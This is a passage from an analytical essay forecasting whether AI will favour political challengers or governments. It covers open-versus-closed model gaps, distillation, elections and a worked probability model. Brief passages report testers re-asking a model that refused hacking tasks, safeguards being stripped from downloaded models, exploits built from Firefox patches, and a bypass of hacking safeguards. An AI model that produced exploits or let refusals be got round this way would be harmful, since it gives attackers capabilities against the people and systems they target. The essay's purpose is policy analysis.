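Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier top scores.

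Two groups measured hacking ability separately. Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, and Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October.

| Published | Source | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
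| July 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The general gap has stayed between about three and six months, with no clear trend, and estimates vary as much between measurement methods as they do over time. Hammond expected the gap to widen by 2028–2031, partly because larger models cost so much to train, but it has not widened so far. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, on the blog Interconnects, predicts that open models will not keep up in every area. The longer gap in hacking is consistent with this prediction.

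Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the gap in ability can still grow. Closed models were doubling the length of the tasks they could handle every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months meant that the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one could. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. At that pace, the same 4.4-month gap would mean that the best closed model could handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

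### Distillation and chip limits

The gap is short partly because of *distillation*, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Because the stronger model already produces good answers, the copy takes less research and computing to build. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

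People disagree about how much distillation matters. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation alone can only help a developer follow, because it requires a stronger model to copy. It also requires access to that model's answers, so if a company keeps a model from the public for two months, outsiders cannot train on its answers during that time. Tighter checks on customers would have a similar effect, although a developer could get round them with false accounts.

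American chip limits also slow the same companies by lengthening the time between their releases. A company's gap with the leaders is smallest when it releases a new model and grows until the next one. If Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, released a model every twelve months instead of every six, as it reportedly expects to without access to Nvidia chips abroad, its average gap would grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the leaders as before.

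This would also affect challengers elsewhere, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. If the Chinese government told its companies to stop publishing their models, users would have to fall back on models like Amazon's Ergo. In Raschka's comparison, Ergo is 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How Claude Mythos reached the public

Anthropic's most capable hacking model is an example of this spread. Organisations the company chose had access to Claude Mythos Preview about two months before the public got a model of the same class with added safeguards.

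Competition shortened the wait for wider access to AI hacking ability, because a single company can delay its spread only until a rival sells something similar. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

People who wanted the same ability without safeguards had to wait longer. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict when open-weight models would match April's jumps. In October Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, had reached the level closed models were at six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was already in use by August, so it was probably still short of Mythos Preview. Any group without Anthropic's approval was then at least six months behind the companies that had it.

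### Who has used AI against those in power

Protesters have used AI mainly to inform people. In 2024 Kenyans built chatbots that answered questions about an unpopular finance bill and about government corruption, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*. President William Ruto dropped the bill that June, after protesters had stormed parliament and police had killed some of them. Nobody has measured what the chatbots added, and the protests would probably have been as large without them. The chatbots spread information, which Enikolopov and colleagues found mattered less than coordination in Russia's 2011 protests.

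The best evidence of an electoral gain comes from a small Japanese party. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered more than 8,000 questions from voters. He lost, then founded Team Mirai, which now has 12 of the 713 seats in Japan's parliament. Its AI interviewer asks voters what they think of particular bills, and the party has cited the answers in committee and changed its platform because of them. In *How Candidates Could Use AI for Good* (September 2026), Schneier and Sanders report more than 300,000 messages across 16,000 of these interviews.

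Winning seats was a real result for Team Mirai, a party founded in 2025, but 16,000 interviews are few in a country with about 100 million voters. People may have voted for it because they liked a new party of engineers, regardless of what its software did. Larger rivals could also copy its tools, which it publishes for any party to use.

AI has mostly brought American outsiders attention. Jason Palmer, a little-known businessman who used AI avatars in his campaign, beat Biden in American Samoa's Democratic contest in 2024, by 51 votes to 40. Shamaine Daniels, the first candidate for Congress to use a conversational AI robocaller, lost her primary in Pennsylvania. Such tools lose their novelty once every campaign uses them.

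AI has made production cheaper for independent media but may be reducing their readership. Schneier and Sanders report in *Will AI break democracy or fix it?* that people in the Boston area made a local news programme with Google's NotebookLM, which can turn a dull public document into a podcast. But The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* cites a study from early 2026 which found that when Google put an AI summary above its search results, clicks to other sites fell by 38% and the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72%. A small news site that depends on search traffic could lose more from the drop in clicks than it saves on production.

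Newcomers have done best in the AI business itself. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, and within three years their models were only months behind those of Google and OpenAI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. However, these companies are challenging other companies rather than governments, and they have to stay on good terms with the Chinese government.

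### AI in the American midterms of 2026

The congressional elections of November 2026 were a large test of whether cheap AI helps outsiders, as Persily expected. In Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026), the conservative organiser Mark Meckler predicted that AI would change who can compete.

The tools were affordable. Schneier and Sanders went through campaign finance records for *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI* (October 2026) and found that at least 80 federal campaigns and committees had paid OpenAI since 2024, but only about $50,000 in total, or roughly $600 each. But the largest buyer was the Republican National Committee, and the five candidates the essay lists as top users were all sitting members of Congress. The records leave out consultants, who probably do most of the AI work.

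Advertising cost far more. By early autumn the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads with AI-generated material, backed by at least $80 million, or almost $500,000 an ad on average. By 11 October it had found 220 such videos, more than 70% of which did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026).

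Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, according to the final figure that Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, citing the Poynter Institute. That was over 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 then. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party, which held the presidency and both houses of Congress, were behind about 90% of the ads. In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), Sanders and Schneier expected the gap between the parties' use of AI to widen.

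These figures suggest, but do not prove, that established groups gained more than outsiders. The ads are grouped by party, and a Republican who challenges a Democratic member of Congress is an outsider in that race. The figures also measure what groups paid to show the ads, not whether the ads won votes. A better test would compare challengers who used AI heavily with similar challengers who did not.

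The figures weaken the argument about cost. AI makes an advert cheap to produce, but a campaign still has to buy airtime, as Coughlin did in the 1930s.

The AI industry also spent heavily on the elections. Jewish World Review's *AI reshaping politics* reports that the industry pledged $275 million for federal and state races and had spent $44.5 million on federal primaries. Davis Vanguard adds that only one of 20 candidates funded by AI interests in Texas and North Carolina lost her primary. Donors often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway, so the money may have made less difference than that record suggests.

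### When criminals and armed groups gain

Hammond also argues that AI will strengthen people whom almost everyone wants to stop. He compares it to cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothing. Most people would use them harmlessly, but a few voyeurs would be enough to make everyone demand inspections. He points to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when 19 men caused changes in airport security and surveillance that outlasted the fear of terrorism. He thinks the United States overreacted, and he expects the same reasoning to spread from airports to ordinary places.

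The danger from AI-assisted hacking is already measurable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with Firefox. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw behind it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Safeguards offer little protection because anyone who downloads a model can remove them. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again.

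Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic in the article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

So far, the US government has not responded as Hammond feared. Mozilla reports that the government debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover these models.

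A serious attack using AI could lead governments to restrict it, and controls aimed at criminals can spread to dissidents, as Russia's website blacklist did. Dissidents could therefore lose the technology even if no protest had ever alarmed the government. Cheap AI would also let officials enforce minor rules that they now overlook. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which had to change its self-driving software in 2022 because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do.

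### Access without equal power

Challengers can get AI in three main ways, and each involves a different compromise between quality and independence:

| Way of using AI | Behind the best public model by | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's servers | Nothing | The developer |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | About 3–7 months | The server company |
| Open-weight model on a personal computer | Up to a year | Nobody, without seizing the computer |

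Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. Authorities can confiscate a dissident's copy of such a model, as they could a cassette tape, but they cannot recall every copy. However, dissidents would be relying on models they did not make. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included full details of the training data, so users would struggle to tell whether a developer had hidden a bias or a loyalty in the model.

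The side with more money can also do more with the same model. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and estimated that one run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. A group with $10,000 could pay for about 217 runs, and a ministry with $10 million for about 217,000. The ministry would find far more of the attacks that succeed only occasionally.

Having more computing power matters less for tasks that need doing only once. A protest movement needs one clear explanation of a finance bill, and running a thousand more copies of the model would not improve it much. AI should therefore help challengers most with writing, translation, legal advice and research, and least with hacking, surveillance and mass persuasion, where more computing power keeps producing more results.

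Challengers who use the best models depend on the developer. According to AISI, a company can monitor how people use a closed model, block particular users and withdraw the model altogether, but cannot do these things with an open one. OpenAI knew what the accounts linked to the Chinese government had asked for because it could read their requests. A government that can compel the company could get the same kind of information about its opponents, and a protest group's chatbot would stop working as soon as the company closed the group's account.

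## Making a forecast for AI from the historical estimate

A forecaster has to weigh the arguments on both sides against the historical cases and commit to an answer that events could prove wrong. This takes six steps: writing the question, choosing a starting rate, dating what has already happened, adjusting for the ways AI differs from earlier media, working out probabilities, and listing the signs that should change them.

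### A question with a checkable answer

A forecast of whether AI will strengthen challengers or those in power needs to specify a country, a date and a measure. Without these, two people who disagree today could both claim in 2031 to have been right.

Adding a date and a democracy rating doesn't solve the problem, because the ratings disagree. The V-Dem Institute found that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025. Democracy Without Borders gives the number as 44, up from 42, with 18 becoming more democratic. But the Economist Intelligence Unit's index for the same year, which Democracy Without Borders also summarises, showed the number of full and flawed democracies rising from 77 to 80. Both ratings also reflect wars, recessions and ordinary elections, so neither isolates the effect of AI.

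Precise wording makes a forecast's outcome hard to dispute, but it can exclude events that seem important. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records of predicting world events). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP estimated the chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The ban did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

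A better question about power would be: "In each of the 38 countries that Freedom House assessed in 2026, did the national government or domestic groups trying to change or replace it gain more from AI between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031?"

Three judges, agreed in advance, would decide by 30 June 2032 whether challengers or the government had come out ahead in each of the 38 countries. They would use published evidence of large-scale use by challengers, working control and measured gains. Two votes would decide a country, and the judges would have to pick a side even where the evidence was thin. The overall result would be a gain for challengers if they came out ahead in at least 26 countries (about two-thirds), a gain for those in power if governments came out ahead in at least 26, and mixed by country otherwise.

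"AI" here includes facial recognition as well as chatbots, because leaving out surveillance would bias the question towards challengers. The question treats only governments as incumbents, so a shift of power from ministers to AI companies would need a separate question.

### The starting rate

The *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecast starts from. Challengers had a window in 67% of the fifteen historical cases, but AI resembles some of those cases much more than others. Training a leading model is expensive and depends on a few suppliers, as broadcasting did, and challengers had a window in only one of the four telegraph and radio cases. Copying a finished open-weight model costs almost nothing, as copying a cassette did, and challengers had a window in all six cassette and internet cases. A forecaster could therefore start from either 25% or 100% by choosing the more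 convenient comparison.

Using all five media avoids that choice. The same two-thirds rule sorts them as follows:

- Challengers gained from cassettes (one case out of one).
- Those in power gained from the telegraph (two out of two).
- Printing (windows in three of five cases) and radio (one of two) were mixed.
- The internet gave challengers a window in five out of five cases, but those cases are on the list because of their large protests. A full list of countries would probably look mixed.

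Of the five media, one favoured challengers, one favoured those in power and three were mixed. Five cases are too few to support rates of 20%, 20% and 60%, so a common correction adds one imaginary case to each outcome. This gives starting rates of 25% for challengers, 25% for those in power and 50% for mixed. Counting the internet as a gain for challengers instead of mixed would change the rates to 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%.

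### The first controls on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days earlier, three Chinese agencies had issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for AI that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, according to China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023*. China's interim rules for public chatbots followed in August 2023.

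The first American measures were mostly voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. President Biden's executive order that October told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021. The Act's dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

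| Measure | Date | Time after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| China issues its deep synthesis rules | 25 November 2022 | 5 days before |
| Those rules take effect | 10 January 2023 | 6 weeks |
| American companies make voluntary promises | 21 July 2023 | 8 months |
| China's chatbot rules take effect | 15 August 2023 | 8 months |
| Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 | 11 months |
| The EU's first bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 26 months |
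| The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 months |
| The US restricts two named models | 12 June 2026 | 42 months |
| The EU's first rules for high-risk systems are due | 2 December 2027 | 60 months |
| All of the EU's high-risk rules are due | 2 August 2028 | 68 months |

China's chatbot rules came sooner after public release than the first law in any of the printing or internet cases. Printers in Germany worked for 29 years before the first papal order, and China's first internet rules came about a year after public access. Only the telegraph and radio laws came before the public could use the technology.

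But working control can come well after the first rule. The Chinese government took about a year and a half to go from its first rule on Weibo to working control of it, and the English crown took 28 years to do the same with printing. If AI in China followed the Weibo timeline, the government would have had working control by early 2025, but on the printing timeline control would not come until 2051.

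In May 2026 the EU adopted changes that delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of those standards appeared only in October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes only gave Brussels more time. Parts of the Act also restrict governments, by banning social scoring and limiting police use of facial recognition. Such rules can protect challengers, so a forecaster should record whom each rule restricts as well as its date.

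The American order of June 2026 comes closest to effective control. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as an unprecedented use of export controls. A letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreigner, including the company's own employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both of its newest models for everyone that night. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards against hacking, which Anthropic called a narrow problem.

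The order lasted 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so the order probably did little to hinder anyone who wanted to organise a protest. It was too short to count as working control, which requires a restriction to hold for a year. But it showed that the government could deny a closed model to everyone within hours, using powers it already had.

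The forecast lacks a date for when AI began to favour challengers. Team Mirai's 16,000 interviews in Japan reached well under 0.1% of voters, far short of a threshold such as 1% of the population. If facial recognition and chatbots count as one technology, challengers in China never had a period of advantage, because the police's measured gain came first.

### How far forecasters have misjudged AI

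Forecasts of AI's political effects depend on what AI will be able to do, and forecasters have recently expected too little. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He included his own:

| Subject and forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
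| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

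Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, cites the institute's September 2025 finding that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

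Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores, on which going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, even though its capabilities arrived earlier than forecast. For a question that ends in 2031, this suggests moving the forecast dates for AI capabilities earlier, perhaps by several years, without assuming that ministries or protest movements will change as quickly.

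### Four ways AI differs from earlier media

Besides carrying messages, AI can do work itself. This favours those in power when the work is surveillance, and challengers when it is drafting or legal research that they could not otherwise afford. The evidence is stronger for surveillance, because Beraja and colleagues measured what Chinese police gained from facial recognition. The larger claim, that AI will let rulers manage without soldiers and officials, is still only an argument.

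AI also improves during the window. The hand press hardly changed between 1557 and 1695, but the leading AI models change every few months. Each new model gives quick adopters another opening, but it also gives slow adopters a better tool when they finally act. There is little evidence about which side benefits more.

AI companies are powerful, and they have a degree of control over their users that Philips never had over people who copied cassettes. This favours those in power as long as governments can put pressure on the companies, and the order of June 2026 is good evidence that they can. Open-weight models weaken the effect. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October 2026 one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher on a general index than the best public models from OpenAI and Google.

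Entrenchment might prevent any later window. Challengers in Iran lost their advantage in 2010 and found another in 2017, but they could not do so under a regime that AI had made permanent. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes an extreme case in which one person commands millions of superintelligent systems. This possibility strongly favours those in power, but the evidence for it is weak, and current conditions are far from that extreme. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Entrenchment by 2031 therefore seems unlikely enough to leave out of the probabilities, though it would make a wrong forecast much more harmful.

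### AI in the adoption model

The adoption model described earlier has three inputs: how fast both sides take up a technology, how many years the government lags, and how many times the challengers' resources it has. If we assume that each side takes about 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use (a growth rate of 2), that the government starts two years late, and that it has five times the challengers' resources, the window lasts 2.4 years from when challengers reach 10% of their eventual use.

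The table halves and doubles each input in turn while holding the others fixed:

| Input | Window if halved | Window at the assumed value | Window if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's lag (2 years) | 0.8 years | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
| Government's resources (5 times) | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| Growth rate (2 a year) | 1.7 years | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |

Within this range, the forecast depends on how long those in power lag behind challengers. With a lag of four years, challengers would be ahead for most of 2027–2031, but with a lag of six months they would have no window. There is little evidence on the lag for AI, since the two-month lag in Syria was for Facebook rather than AI, and the American government's list of AI uses doesn't include results.

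Resources matter more when the gap is very large. If a ministry spends a thousand times as much on hacking as a protest group, the group has no window in the model unless the government lags by at least three and a half years. For a task that only needs to be done once, the ratio might be 1.5, and the window would last 3.4 years.

The gap between closed and open-weight models also changes the ratio. Multiplying the government's resources by 2.3, the estimated gap in task length, crudely accounts for this and shortens the window from 2.4 years to 1.8.

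### What surveyed experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 362 people with foreign-policy expertise between April and June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal) reports that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035. The other 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have that ability. Only 10% chose a position near the middle.

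The split partly follows age. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or older expected concentration, against about 57% of those aged 35 to 64. The older group made up 41% of the people who gave their age, so most of a younger panel might have expected concentration. Because 84% of respondents lived in North America, the survey is weak evidence of what people expect in countries where governments censor the internet.

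Respondents also thought companies would gain at governments' expense. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 75% expected groups outside the state to gain leverage over it, and almost 70% thought AI companies would be the most powerful of these groups. Only 5% expected courts, regulators and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. An AI company that gains power over a ministry does not necessarily help protesters, so these answers are not a forecast that challengers will gain.

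LEAP's forecasters considered a more extreme result, in which more of the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the typical forecaster expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will turn authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. The same experts gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release by 2030.

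Surveys of AI researchers are less useful here. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, malicious use (11%) and misuse (10%) were among the most common worries, but both labels could cover use by criminals as well as by governments.

### A worked forecast

The probabilities below are illustrative because the adjustments are judgements. Each adjustment multiplies an outcome's starting weight, and dividing the three results by their total makes them add up to 100%.

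AI does work as well as carrying messages, which multiplies the weight of "those in power gain" by 1.5. The power of AI's makers multiplies it by about 1.5 again. This second multiplier uses the 46% chance of concentration from the foreign-policy survey, and assumes that concentration would double the weight and diffusion would leave it unchanged. AI's improvement gets a multiplier of 1 because it is unclear which side it would favour, and entrenchment gets 1 because it is unlikely to happen by 2031.

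| | Challengers gain | Mixed by country | Those in power gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| AI does work | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| Its makers are powerful | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| Main forecast | 19% | 38% | 43% |
| Sceptic's forecast | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| Optimist's forecast | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The sceptic doubts that challengers will gain and doubles the weight for those in power at each step. In the adoption model, the sceptic expects governments to lag by a year or less, while the optimist expects a lag of about four years. The optimist doubles the challengers' weight because small groups have the most to gain from cheap work, and makes no adjustment for the companies' power because she expects open-weight models to offset it.

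Counting the internet as a gain for challengers in the starting rates would raise the challengers' chance in the main forecast from 19% to 29%. The chance for those in power would stay at 43%.

A country-level estimate gives a rough check on the main forecast. Seven of the ten cases since printing had a window, and an estimated two-thirds of those windows lasted more than five years, the length of the forecast period. Multiplying these shares gives challengers a lasting lead in about 47% of countries, or 18 of the 38. Adding five quiet captures that historians may have missed lowers this to 31%, or 12 countries. Across the two estimates, governments would be ahead in 20 to 26 countries. The low end is a mixed result, and the high end is just enough for "those in power gain". This agrees with the main forecast, though both use the same few cases.

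In 2032 anyone could score the forecasts with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the result (1 for the outcome that happened, 0 for the others). Lower is better, and a forecast of one-third for each outcome would always score 0.67. The main forecast would score 0.51 if those in power gained, 0.60 if the result was mixed and 0.98 if challengers gained.

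One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it would be better to forecast all 38 countries separately as well. AI makes this practical. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points a question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse, so it is better to average the best few. Conditional questions, such as how a tighter chip rule would change the result, are harder, and Alexander lists them among the unsolved problems.

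### Signs that should change the forecast

| Sign | Favours | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models fall more than a year behind closed ones | Those in power | Epoch AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI |
| Open-weight models match the best closed ones for six months | Challengers | The same three |
| A government keeps a major model from the public for a year | Those in power | US Commerce Department notices and Digital Policy Alert |
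| A challenger's AI campaign reaches 1% of a country's people | Challengers | Campaign records and independent surveys |
| Protest falls where police adopt language models, in a study like Beraja and colleagues' | Those in power | Economics and political science journals |
| Agencies report AI systems in routine use, with results | Those in power, through a shorter lag | The US government's list of federal AI uses |
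| EU limits on police and border AI apply on time in December 2027 | Challengers in Europe | The European Parliament's timeline |
| More governments block chatbots or dictate their political answers | Those in power | Freedom House's yearly internet report |

Forecasters should decide how far each sign would move the forecast before it appears. If open-weight models fell more than a year behind, for example, the multiplier for the makers' power might rise from 1.5 to 2, which would move the main forecast to 17% for challengers, 33% for mixed and 50% for those in power. If an opposition campaign that relied on AI reached 1% of the population in several countries, doubling the challengers' weight would instead move the main forecast to 32%, 32% and 36%.

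A single dramatic event should usually count for less than either of these. The June 2026 order stopped two of the most capable models in the world overnight, but it ended before the end of the month. On 12 June, raising the weight for those in power would have made sense only if a similar order seemed likely to last, or if the government had aimed this one at its opponents.
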